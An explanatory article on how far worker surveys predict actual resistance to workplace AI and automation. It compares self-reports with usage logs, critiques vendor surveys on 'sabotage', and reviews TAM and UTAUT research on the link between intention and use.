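# Stated attitudes and actual resistance to workplace automation: how far surveys can be trusted in forecasts and policy

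## What surveys of workers and records of their behaviour each measure

Workplace automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software. Workers have responded to it with enthusiasm, indifference, quiet avoidance and sometimes strikes, and people who plan automation projects or forecast the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) need to estimate which response to expect. Resistance means behaviour that prevents, delays or weakens the intended use of a technology at work, whatever the motive. Surveys record what workers say about a technology, while software logs, incident reports and on-site observers' notes record what workers do with it. These sources often give different estimates of how much resistance there is.

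One British trial produced both survey answers and usage records. The Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for three months from October 2024. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found that 72% of the staff who answered its questions were satisfied or very satisfied. Yet users averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day over 63 working days, or about 72 each, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. PC Perspective's *The M365 Copilot Assitants, Zey Do Nothing* (2025) reports that about 66% used the assistant at least once a week and 30% at least once a day.

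In the department's trial, 72% of the licence holders who returned a diary asking for their views were satisfied with the tool, while users averaged 1.14 actions a day. The respondents could have answered honestly, since a person can like a tool but need it only twice a week. The figures also cover different people, because the usage average includes all the trial's users, but only 32% of licence holders returned the diary. The evaluation therefore documents satisfaction for roughly 23% of licence holders. About 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers, though the department found no significant difference in satisfaction between them and the randomly chosen staff. It would have been badly wrong to forecast heavy use from the satisfaction rate or to infer dislike from the usage average.

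### Attitude, intention, expectation and behaviour

Survey questions about technology come in four kinds, and it is easy to report an answer to one kind as an answer to another.

- A stated attitude is what a person says they feel or believe about a technology. "How do you feel about your employer's use of AI?"
- A stated intention is what a person says they will do. "Do you intend to use the new drafting assistant in the next month?"
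- A stated expectation is a person's own estimate of how likely they are to do it, obstacles included. "How likely is it that you will actually use the drafting assistant in the next month?"
- Revealed behaviour is what people do, as an observer or a machine records it. The nearest survey question is "On how many days last week did you use the drafting assistant?", but the answer is still a report, and depends on memory and candour.

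The difference between intention and expectation matters when something could stop a worker from acting. In the 1980s, Paul Warshaw and Fred Davis defined an intention as a conscious plan and an expectation as a prediction. The review *Predicting consumers’ trial/adoption of new technology* gives the example of a young scholar who intends to publish in a top journal but does not expect to. It also reports that when Warshaw and Davis compared the two measures with later behaviour, the correlations (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) were about the same for acts fully under a person's control, at .476 for intention and .441 for expectation. For goals that a person might fail to reach, the correlation fell to .091 for intention but only to .307 for expectation. Using new software at work is often such a goal, because it depends on training, access and time.

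Published figures do not always separate intention from expectation. Davis and Warshaw's *What Do Intention Scales Measure?* (1992) reports three experiments with 203 American students in which the standard seven-point intention scales often measured expectation instead. The wording of the question is therefore a better guide to what was measured than the label on the chart.

Research on health behaviour suggests that people who say they don't intend to act are more likely to do as they say than people who say they do. The US National Cancer Institute summarises a review in which, at the median, 93% of people who did not intend to adopt a healthy behaviour did not adopt it, whereas about half of those who intended to adopt one never did. The technology acceptance model, the best-known theory of software uptake, also uses intention to predict behaviour. Taking a cancer test is unlike opening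 a program, but if the health findings carry over to software, a worker's stated intention not to use a program deserves more weight than a stated intention to use it.

### Forms of resistance, and who can see them

Resistance at work ranges from barely noticeable to openly hostile. Non-use is leaving the tool alone, and delay is putting off the training, the login or the switch-over date. A workaround is doing the job in a way that departs from the procedure the system was designed to enforce, such as keeping a private spreadsheet beside the official database. An override is a recorded decision to reject a system's recommendation or alert. Token compliance is appearing to use a system while doing the work another way. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the system, its data or its output. In a strike, workers stop work altogether.

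The order reflects how far each act departs from what the employer intended, not how blameworthy it is. A pharmacist who overrides a mistaken alert, for example, helps the hospital.

| Form | Survey | Usage log | On-site observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | Yes, if the question names the tool | Yes, but without the reason | Yes, for the people and days watched |
| Delay | Poorly; people answer "soon" | Yes, as a late first use | Only over repeated visits |
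| Workaround | Sometimes, if people trust the promise of anonymity | Seldom; the work has left the system | Yes, usually the best source |
| Override | A rough frequency | Yes, each one | Yes, often with the reason |
| Token compliance | Seldom | Counts it as use, unless someone reads the content | Yes, given time for people to relax |
| Sabotage | Only as a confession | Perhaps the damage, rarely the intent | Rarely; people wait until they are alone |
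| Strike | Willingness beforehand | A halt in activity | Yes |

The Copilot pilot used all three instruments, and their results did not agree. Staff diaries suggested that the assistant might save time on data analysis. Partly because it worried about bias in self-reports, the department also observed six Copilot users and five colleagues without a licence as they carried out tasks. According to Computing, the Copilot users took longer over data analysis in Excel and were less accurate. Eleven people are too few to settle how good the tool is, but the diaries and activity counts could not have shown that it might make data analysis slower or less accurate.

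Researchers can also use logs, surveys and interviews in sequence. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of AI search in a company's human resources software, began with the search logs, used a survey of 25 employees in six countries to connect the logs to people's experience, and then moved to interviews. The survey helped the researchers decide what to ask in the interviews. It was too small to estimate how common any view or experience was, and the study does not use it for that.

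Finished work is a poor substitute for surveys or records of behaviour. Employers commonly take an adequate email or a closed ticket as proof that someone did the work in the usual way, but workers can use AI to produce the same result. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), workers told an AI interviewer about uses of AI that they hid from managers and clients. These accounts are self-reported and come from recruited volunteers, so they show that such concealment happens but not how often.

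### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

Doubts about whether survey answers match behaviour go back at least to the 1930s. Early in that decade, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States by car with a young Chinese couple, at a time when hostility to Chinese people was common and written into immigration law. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests, and 92% of the 128 that replied said no. A comparison group that the couple had never visited gave similar answers.

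LaPiere's 1934 study became the standard proof that people say one thing and do another, but it has a serious flaw. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recall Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. An owner could have refused by letter while a desk clerk gave them a room. The letter also didn't describe the guests who had actually arrived, a neat, smiling couple accompanied by an American academic.

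Workers and firms can report different levels of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared two European surveys from 2024. In one, interviewers asked workers face to face whether they used generative AI; in the other, IT managers answered online for the whole firm. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much as German and Austrian workers. Some gaps like this probably come from AI that runs in the background, unseen by workers. A smaller number of country and industry groups had the opposite pattern, with many workers using AI and few firms reporting it. This fits shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. The questions also differed, so the gap does not measure dishonesty on either side.

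Researchers also dispute what LaPiere showed. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argued that readers had misunderstood him. On their reading, he found a gap between people's questionnaire answers and their real attitudes, meaning their tendency to act in a certain way, rather than a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues class his letter as a question about intention. Either way, the study counts against treating a written answer as a forecast of what someone will do in a particular situation, which was LaPiere's own worry.

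By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared what people said with what they did. In some, researchers tried to predict absence and resignations from job satisfaction, or attendance at union meetings from attitudes to unions. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed this literature and concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of .30 means that attitudes account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker in effect proposed giving up the concept of attitude. Kelman replied in 1974 that the review relied heavily on experiments and neglected survey studies in which the link was much stronger.

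### The matching principle

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein thought that researchers had been comparing attitudes with behaviour that did not correspond to them. Any behaviour involves an action, a target, a setting and a time, and a survey question may specify all, some or none of these. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), they reviewed the existing studies and found strong relations only where the question and the behaviour matched in at least target and action. Across the studies, the degree of correspondence correlated at .83 with the strength of the relation.

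In 1995, Kraus pooled eight studies that varied how closely the attitude measure matched the behaviour and held everything else constant. This was a stronger test than comparing separate studies, which could have differed in other ways. Attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated with it at .54 and general attitudes at .13, which means they explained about 29% and less than 2% of the variation in behaviour, respectively.

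*Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of US workers worried about the future impact of AI in the workplace and 36% felt hopeful about it. That worry is almost no use for predicting whether a claims handler in Leeds will use a particular summarising tool next month, because it has a broad target, no action and no specific time. A question matched to that behaviour would be "Will you use the summarising tool (target and action) on the claims you handle at your desk (setting) during March (time)?"

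General questions are still useful because general attitudes can predict behaviour added up over many acts. When Fishbein and Ajzen asked people in 1974 about 100 religious behaviours, general attitudes to religion predicted single acts poorly but correlated at between .61 and .71 with the total. Similarly, a general measure of hostility to automation may help predict how a worker behaves across several years and systems, but it is unlikely to predict their response to a single rollout.

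Stated attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have direct experience of the object. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some students tried out several kinds of puzzle and others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. Stated interest correlated with which puzzles students chose to do in their free time at about .5 in the first group and about .2 in the second. Most surveys that precede an automation project question people who, like the second group, have no direct experience. Many of the higher correlations in this literature also rely on a second questionnaire to measure behaviour. In one study of exercise, researchers asked people about their attitude, then asked them two weeks later whether they had exercised. Two answers from the same person are more likely to agree with each other than with a record of what the person did.

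### Why behaviour does not simply reveal preference

Logs do not settle whether workers accept automation, because they record what people did under the conditions of their job, including being under orders, being watched and having no alternative. If a warehouse picker gets every instruction from a handset, the logs will show perfect use of it, whatever the picker's opinion of the device.

Workers may also use AI less when they are being watched. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace in which workers competed for contract extensions. They relied less on AI when a human resources evaluator could see how much they used it, because they feared that relying on it would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement. By the study's benchmark, one in four potentially successful collaborations between worker and AI failed as a result. A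 log of their AI use would have reflected the effect of being observed as well as any reluctance of their own.

Workers can also feel pressure to accept whatever the system proposes. A participant in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in different workplace roles, said of AI recommendations that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A low override rate in such a workplace may mean that the recommendations are good, or that workers have stopped challenging them.

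The most important fact to establish about any usage figure is whether the use was voluntary. Use is voluntary when workers can do the job without the tool and face no penalty for not using it. It is mandatory when the employer requires it, by rule or by removing the old way of working. Many workplaces fall in between. In the Copilot pilot, nobody had to use the assistant, but staff told the Department for Business and Trade that they were less likely to use it if colleagues and line managers were hesitant about it. Where use is voluntary, non-use is some evidence of what people want. Under a mandate, the usage count mostly measures enforcement, and reluctance affects how well workers use the tool, which the count doesn't record.

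*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed a large medical-device firm in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025. After a month of voluntary use, 14.8% had submitted at least one query. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit 200 queries a month, with a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. Another 31.2% of employees tried the tool for the first time in April and 9.1% in May, so roughly 45% had still never used it two months into the mandate.

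Employees who did comply aimed for the target of 200 queries. Among those with any use, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% submitted no more than 220, and submissions rose sharply towards the end of each month. The researchers could read every query, which is rare in such studies, and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common when the target fell.

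The mandate had reached everyone at once and left no comparison group, but a later change allowed a cleaner test. From July the firm halved the target to 100, and its branches applied the cut at different times. In branches that had applied it, monthly queries dropped by 29 per employee, or 30%, and about 26 of those 29 were repeats or off-task. A manager who saw only the total would have concluded that AI adoption had shrunk by almost a third, but the number of distinct, work-related queries did not change significantly. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see.

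## Reading a headline figure on resistance to AI

Anyone estimating resistance to an AI project is likely to start with a percentage from a news story. In April 2026, it was widely reported that 29% of employees were sabotaging their company's AI strategy and that 80% of white-collar workers were refusing to adopt AI. Both figures came from surveys commissioned by software companies and measured something much milder than the headlines suggested. Five questions are usually enough to find out what such a figure measures.

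1. Who answered? Look for the conditions a person had to meet to take part, and think about who they left out.
2. What counted? Find the acts or answers behind the headline word, and check whether one instance was enough.
3. Over what period? A worker who avoided a tool once in 30 days is very different from one who never opens it.
4. Who paid for the survey, and what do they sell?
5. Does the full report match the headline? Compare the article with the press release, then with the report, then with any appendix on methods and question wording.

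### Writer's 29%

Writer sells companies a platform for building and running AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. It commissions a yearly survey from the research agency Workplace Intelligence. In its press release of 7 April, Writer (2026) announced that 29% of the employees surveyed, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey covered 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026.

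The survey covered only employees who already used generative AI at work. This condition appears in the methodology note at the end of the press release, but most of the coverage left it out. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 70% of these employees used AI tools for at least half an hour a day. The survey therefore excluded people who had never tried AI or had given it up, who are the most likely to refuse it, and included only people in a position to misuse AI tools. For the workforce as a whole, the 29% could be too low as a measure of refusal or too high as a measure of misuse.

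Writer gave three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. The first two are uses of AI, and they often mean more AI use than the employer wanted. An employee who drops the official assistant for a private chatbot may be resisting that assistant, but subtracting 29% from a forecast of AI use would exclude some of the keenest users. *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won’t Take Their Job*, Wilkins's account of the survey in Futurism, adds another example, passing on poor AI output without fixing it, which is also a use of AI.

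It is hard to tell exactly what Writer counted as sabotage. The first example in its press release is entering proprietary information into public AI tools, but its summary reports that 35% of employees do this, more than the 29% it counted as saboteurs. Writer may have asked two separate questions, or counted only some of these cases.

The previous year's edition, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), surveyed 800 American employees in December 2024, again all users of generative AI, and put the share of saboteurs at 31%. Its breakdown shows that 27% of all employees had entered company information into a non-approved AI tool, 20% were using tools their employer did not permit, and 16% had not reported an AI security leak they knew about. If the 31% includes all these acts, only 4% of employees were counted as saboteurs without having entered company information into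 a non-approved tool.

Deliberate opposition was much rarer. About one in ten employees said they were tampering with performance metrics to make AI look bad, producing poor output on purpose, refusing to use AI tools or outputs, or refusing AI training. Writer's wording leaves it unclear whether that figure is for all these acts combined or for each one. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* treats it as the combined figure. On that reading, deliberate acts made up about a third of the headline figure, and even these included refusing training.

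The coverage gave the opposite impression. The press release for that edition, Workplace Intelligence's *AI Adoption Study* (2025), used refusal to use AI as its example of sabotage. TechRepublic then reported that 31% of employees admitted to refusing AI tools or outputs, about three times the share in the survey. The press release also gave a figure of 41% for Generation Z, but the report's main text gave it for Generation Z and millennials combined. A reader who compared it with the 44% for 2026 would see a trend, although the two figures cover different age groups.

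In 2026 the language became stronger. Writer's download page, *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), described the 29% as "actively sabotaging" their employer's strategy. The day after the press release, Fortune ran a headline saying that young workers were intentionally sabotaging AI out of fear for their jobs. But the article itself, Angelo's *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (2026), reported that 30% of the self-declared saboteurs gave that fear as a reason, or about 9% of the employees surveyed.

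Writer benefits when employers worry about unapproved tools, because it sells an approved one. Wilkins quotes the 2026 report's advice that companies invest in "higher-quality AI platforms and partners". The survey is also marketing. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* (2026) quotes a Writer vice-president who praises the agency for "driving lead velocity", meaning a faster supply of potential customers, and says their last joint survey got more than 100 media hits in four weeks. This doesn't make the employees' answers false, but it gives Writer a reason to prefer the word "sabotage" to "rule-breaking".

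The survey does support the narrower claim that, among office workers who already use AI in companies of at least 100 people, roughly three in ten admit to breaking the rules on AI or working against their company's plans for it. A security team could use that figure. The one-in-ten figure in the 2025 edition is a better starting point for estimating resistance, though it comes only from American AI users at the end of 2024.

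### From WalkMe's 54% to Fortune's 80%

WalkMe, owned by the software company SAP, sells software that guides people through workplace applications. In early 2026 it surveyed 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Its press release of 9 April, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), reported that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work manually at least once in the past 30 days, and that a "further" 33% had not used AI at all. WalkMe described these results as "outright rejection".

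Fortune published Lichtenberg's *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (2026) the same day, with the headline claim that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse adoption mandates". The article combined the 54% and the 33% into "roughly eight in 10", although they add up to 87%. The headline also mentioned mandates, but WalkMe published no result on whether employers had required anyone to use AI. UC Today's *44% of Gen Z Workers Are Sabotaging Your Enterprise AI Rollout* (2026) repeated the 80% five days later, and after a week Fortune (2026) referred to "the 80% still holding out".

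WalkMe's full report, *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), contradicts this reading of the 33%. Of the workers who had not used AI, WalkMe wrote, "They're not resisting. They haven't been reached." Lichtenberg repeated the point near the end of his article and added that this group reported the least training and support but also the most anxiety about disruption. Some of them may therefore be reluctant as well as unreached, but the published results don't justify counting them all as refusers.

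The 54% figure is also less clear in the report than in the press release. The report states that more than half of workers abandon their "enterprise tools" at least once a month, but "enterprise tools" could include payroll or sales software as well as AI. The sentence appears on a page about why workers skip AI, so WalkMe probably had AI at least partly in mind. The appendices include none of the survey questions and don't define "bypass" or "abandon". For WalkMe's separate software records, they define a "tool" as any distinct application that employees accessed, whether or not it uses AI.

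WalkMe also applies the 54% figure to two different groups. In the running text of the report, it is the share of workers using eight or more applications who completed a task "without software or AI at all". In the press release, it is the share of all workers. WalkMe argues that abandonment rises with the number of applications, in which case the share among all workers should be lower than in the first group. It does not reconcile the two figures.

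Even if the 54% is right, it is a poor measure of rejection, because it includes anyone who bypassed AI once in 30 days, even someone who used it for fifty other tasks. WalkMe also found that over half of workers used AI at least weekly and one in four used it daily. If a third of workers had not used AI, both the weekly users and the people who bypassed AI must come from the remaining 67%. At least 37% of all workers must then be in both groups (54 + 50 − 67), so at least two-thirds of those who bypassed AI also used it every week.

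WalkMe's results do show that partial use is common:

- 55% of workers trusted AI only for simple, non-critical tasks, and 9% trusted it for high-impact work.
- 37% skipped AI when using it meant breaking off their work and moving data between systems by hand.
- 28% stopped using it in the middle of a task when it lost track of what they were doing.
- 45% had used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days, which is hard to square with a general refusal of AI.

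A planner could reasonably infer from these answers that many employees will use a new tool for a narrow range of tasks, and that usage per person will be lower than if the tool replaced the old way of working.

WalkMe has a commercial interest in both halves of its findings. It sells a product that addresses the problem of abandoned software, and its report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. Because it sells guidance, it also benefits more if workers "haven't been reached" than if they have made up their minds. The report also compares executives' estimates of how many applications their staff use with WalkMe's software records, which are a different kind of evidence from the survey answers.

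In August 2026 WalkMe released another survey, of 2,037 working American adults, with very different results. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Workers are lying less about AI* that 90% felt confident using AI, although half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. The share who admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3%. The two surveys do not show that workers moved from rejection to confidence between April and August, because the first covered behaviour in 14 countries and the second covered how confident Americans felt.

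### Software Finder's half

The third widely quoted figure of 2026 came from Software Finder, a software comparison site. It surveyed 1,005 employed Americans in June and announced that 50% were resisting AI tools at work. The 50% combined workers who described themselves as "wait-and-see", reluctant, or active avoiders of new AI tools. By July, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in Fortune, had described these workers as "actively resisting" and cited the figure alongside Writer's 29%.

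Software Finder's more specific questions produced much lower figures. When asked how they first responded to a new AI tool, 36% of workers said they tried it while keeping their old way of working, 17% began using it right away, and 15% avoided it unless their employer required it. Keeping the old method during a trial is ordinary caution. The 15% are closer to what most people mean by resistance, though the phrase "unless required" suggests that many of them would comply with an order. Even then, they might not use the tool well, since 13% of workers admitted to pretending to use AI while doing the task by hand.

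The sample also differs from the American workforce. Millennials made up 57% of it and baby boomers 5%, and Software Finder mentions no adjustment for this. In the survey, workers who resisted AI earned about 20% less on average than those who embraced it, but resistance was also highest in wholesale and retail (58%) and lowest in technology (37%), so much of the pay gap may reflect the jobs people do.

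### A probability sample for comparison

The polling company Gallup recruits its panel by probability sampling, selecting people at random from the population. Random selection lets a pollster calculate how far a result is likely to be from the true figure by chance. Gallup then adjusts the results to match the national population on age, gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Writer, WalkMe and Software Finder describe no such method. In February 2026 Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but Gallup's margin is somewhat wider because of the adjustments.

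Surveys from the same winter show how much the choice of respondents matters. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's figure for daily AI use.

| Survey | Who could take part | Share using AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Writer, December 2025 to January 2026 | Office employees already using generative AI | 70%, for at least 30 minutes |
| WalkMe, first quarter of 2026 | Office and hybrid workers at organisations of 1,000 or more | About 25% |
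| Gallup, February 2026 | US employees in general | 13% |

Gallup asks employees directly how often they use AI in their job. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of employees used AI daily by August, 32% a few times a week or more, and 53% at least a few times a year. The remaining 47% used it less often or never, but that figure doesn't show why.

Gallup's figures need checking too. They are self-reports, and Gallup warns that question wording can bias them. Its page ends by offering help to companies that want more AI use. The page also reports that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, then later misstates this as 49% of organisations, the kind of slip that produces bad headlines. The two quantities differ because a large employer counts once among organisations but thousands of times among employees.

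Gallup also asked employees why they did not use AI that their organisation made available (Kemp, 2026, *AI in the Workplace*). Of these non-users, who could give more than one reason, 46% preferred to keep working as they were, 43% had concerns about privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% did not believe it could help with their work. Of these reasons, ethical opposition is the least likely to disappear with a better tool, so it gives a rough idea of how many people might refuse AI on principle. Half of all employees in the survey did not use AI even a few times a year, so ethically opposed non-users made up at most about 22% of the workforce. The true share must be well below that, because many non-users work where no AI tools are available.

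## How well stated intentions predict the use of new technology

A survey might find that 60% of a company's staff intend to use a new tool, but to forecast use, a planner also needs the conversion rate, the share of those people who go on to use it. Most research on workplace software instead reports the correlation between how strongly people intend to use a system and how much they use it. The dominant models in that research are the technology acceptance model (TAM) and its successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT).

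### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model (TAM) in the 1980s to predict, after only a brief trial, whether people would accept a computer system. In the model, two beliefs shape people's intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because a program that takes less effort leaves more time for the job.

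In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) asked 152 people how useful and how easy to use they found four programs. For each belief, they rated six statements, such as "I would find the system useful in my job", from likely to unlikely. Among IBM employees who already had the software, perceived usefulness correlated at .63 with how much they said they used it, and ease of use at .45. Among business students who tried two graphics programs for an hour and then predicted their own future use, the correlations were .85 and .59.

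The correlation of .85 means that perceived usefulness accounts for 72% of the variation in the other measure, but both measures are students' answers about the same program, which they had not used at work. The correlation therefore does not show how well either answer predicts actual use. The correlation of .63 is between perceived usefulness and use that had already taken place, so some of the IBM staff may have found the software useful because they had learned to use it.

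A fairer test measures intentions first and use later. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, gave 107 business students a one-hour introduction to a word processor, asked whether they intended to use it, and asked 14 weeks later how much they used it. The early intentions correlated with later use at .35, accounting for about 12% of the variation. Intentions measured at the end of the 14 weeks correlated with use at .63, accounting for about 40%. By then the students knew the program and had formed habits, so their intentions partly described what they were already doing. Staff surveyed before a rollout are in the same position as the students after the one-hour introduction, so .35 is the relevant figure.

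The same study explained intentions much better than use. Perceived usefulness alone accounted for more than half of the variation in intentions at the end of the period. Other people's opinions had no effect, perhaps because the students were free to ignore the program and had no manager to please.

### UTAUT and its 69%

Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight competing models of technology acceptance using data from the same 215 employees of four organisations that were introducing new systems. The employees answered questionnaires three times over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variation in employees' intention to use the systems. The researchers then merged the models into one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which has four main factors.

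| Factor | Sample statement | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | "I would find the system useful in my job" | Intention |
| Effort expectancy | "I would find the system easy to use" | Intention |
| Social influence | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" | Intention |
| Facilitating conditions | "I have the knowledge necessary to use the system" | Use, directly |
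| Intention | "I intend to use the system in the next [n] months" | Use |

Performance expectancy and effort expectancy are close to Davis's usefulness and ease of use. Facilitating conditions are the support, equipment and knowledge a person believes they have. They affect use directly rather than through intention, because a worker who wants to use a system may still lack a licence or a working login. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary change how strongly these factors affect intention and use. Social influence, for example, matters mainly where the employer requires use.

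UTAUT explained 69% of the variation in intention in the original data and 70% in two further organisations. It explained about half of the variation in use, which Venkatesh and colleagues measured from system logs. The 69% describes how well some survey answers predict others, though people often quote it when citing UTAUT as a good predictor of behaviour.

The intention score also combines intention with expectation, which Warshaw and Davis had distinguished in the 1980s. Respondents say whether they intend to use the system, whether they predict they will, and whether they plan to. Combining the two may help the score predict use, since people who expect obstacles can allow for them when they answer about prediction. It also means that a high score doesn't show how much someone wants the system.

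### What the meta-analyses found

In 2010 Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed 79 tests of the technology acceptance model (TAM), without pooling their results, to see which of its measures were associated with actual use. Intention to use a technology was usually associated with use, while perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to be. Most surveys that precede a rollout ask about these last two beliefs.

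Wu and Du (2012), in *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs*, divided measures of use into actual usage, which comes from records; reported usage, which is how much people say they use a system; and assessed usage, which is their rating of how heavily they use it. Intention correlated most strongly with assessed usage and least with actual usage, and Wu and Du concluded that it is not a good surrogate for use. They also found that the usual predictors, such as perceived usefulness, correlate much more closely with intention than with use, so a study that measures only intention will look more successful than one that also measures use.

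*Technology acceptance* (Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister, 2007) found that research on the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) had mostly modelled intention and its effect on self-reported use. Blut, Chong and colleagues' *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* pooled 25,619 effect sizes from 1,935 samples and 737,112 users, the largest collection on the subject. It found that extensions to UTAUT had also concentrated on intention. Researchers had proposed many extra factors to explain intention, but only six studies had proposed any to explain use.

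Blut and colleagues, who include Venkatesh, also doubt that the original model has been properly tested. Most later studies left out age, gender, experience and voluntariness, which were part of the model that reached 69%. Many had small samples, and their results conflict. In one study of mobile payments, for example, ease of use affected intention but usefulness did not, the reverse of the usual finding. The researchers propose adding the technology's fit with existing ways of working, user education, personal innovativeness and cost to the model. Planners should therefore not assume that a UTAUT survey of one workforce will be as accurate as the original.

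Studies of consumers give a more favourable result. *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi, 2020) pooled 60 studies with more than 122,000 observations, using a version of UTAUT for people who buy technology for themselves. The link from intention to use was the strongest in the model and was statistically significant in every study that tested it. Consumers choose and pay for their own phones and apps, so they face fewer obstacles to acting on their intentions than employees who don't control their software, permissions and deadlines.

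Many of the pooled studies also have a problem of timing. Jeyaraj (2021), in *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, examined 113 studies and found that researchers had used "system use" to mean future, current and past behaviour. If one questionnaire asks both how often people use a program and whether they intend to use it, a strong correlation may only show that regular users plan to continue. Such a correlation does not help predict whether people will use a tool that nobody has used yet.

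Jeyaraj did not find that the strength of the link between intention and use varied significantly with the type of respondent, technology, region or measurement design, or with whether use was voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and Du's finding that the measure of use matters a good deal. The disagreement may come from mixing past and future use, which could hide real differences between designs. Until someone separates past from future use in a large set of studies, it is safer to rely on individual studies that measured intention first and took use from logs later.

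### Why one questionnaire inflates the link

Some people tend to agree with any statement. They will agree both that they intend to use a system and that they use it often, so the two answers will correlate even if this tendency has nothing to do with software. This is an example of common method variance, the variation in two measures that comes from measuring them the same way. Mood can also cause it, as can the wish to appear consistent or to look modern to an employer.

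Measuring intention and use in the same questionnaire can substantially inflate the correlation between them. Suppose that the true correlation is .40, and that personal answering habits account for 20% of the variation in every survey answer. If one questionnaire covers both, the expected correlation is 0.8 × .40 + 0.2 = .52, because the shared habits add to the real link. If the researcher compares the same intention answers with a software log, the habits affect only those answers, and the expected correlation is √0.8 × .40 = .36. For the same workers and the same behaviour, intention would appear to explain 27% of the variation in self-reported use but only 13% of the variation in logged use.

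Wu and Du's ranking, with ratings at the top and records at the bottom, is what common method variance would produce. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996), Bernadette Szajna had already measured the use of an email system from records instead of self-reports, and she concluded that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use.

Common method variance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the correlation from logs and the higher one from a single questionnaire. Logs have errors too. They can miss work done on a personal phone or count an idle window as use, and random errors of this kind weaken a correlation. The true correlation between intention and use therefore probably lies between the two figures.

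### What a correlation of .5 is worth

A correlation of .5 between stated intention and later use would be a good result for a survey taken before a rollout. How useful it is depends on whether the aim is to predict one worker's use, a department's average use or how several departments rank. The examples below use invented numbers and assume that both intention and use follow a bell curve, though real use is usually more lopsided, with a few heavy users and many light ones.

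Suppose that staff use a tool 20 times a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Without a survey, the best guess for any worker is 20, and about 95% of workers will fall between 0 and 40. If a worker's stated intention is one standard deviation above average, the best guess rises to 25 and the range becomes 8 to 42, which is only 13% narrower. The survey improves the prediction too little to justify any decision about that person.

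A correlation between intention and use can also be converted into the chance that, of two workers picked at random, the one with the stronger intention will use the tool more. That chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

| Correlation | Example | Variation explained | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| .35 | Intention after one hour, use 14 weeks later | 12% | 61% |
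| .50 | Illustration | 25% | 67% |
| .63 | Intention and use, both at 14 weeks | 40% | 72% |
| .85 | Perceived usefulness and self-predicted use | 72% | 82% |

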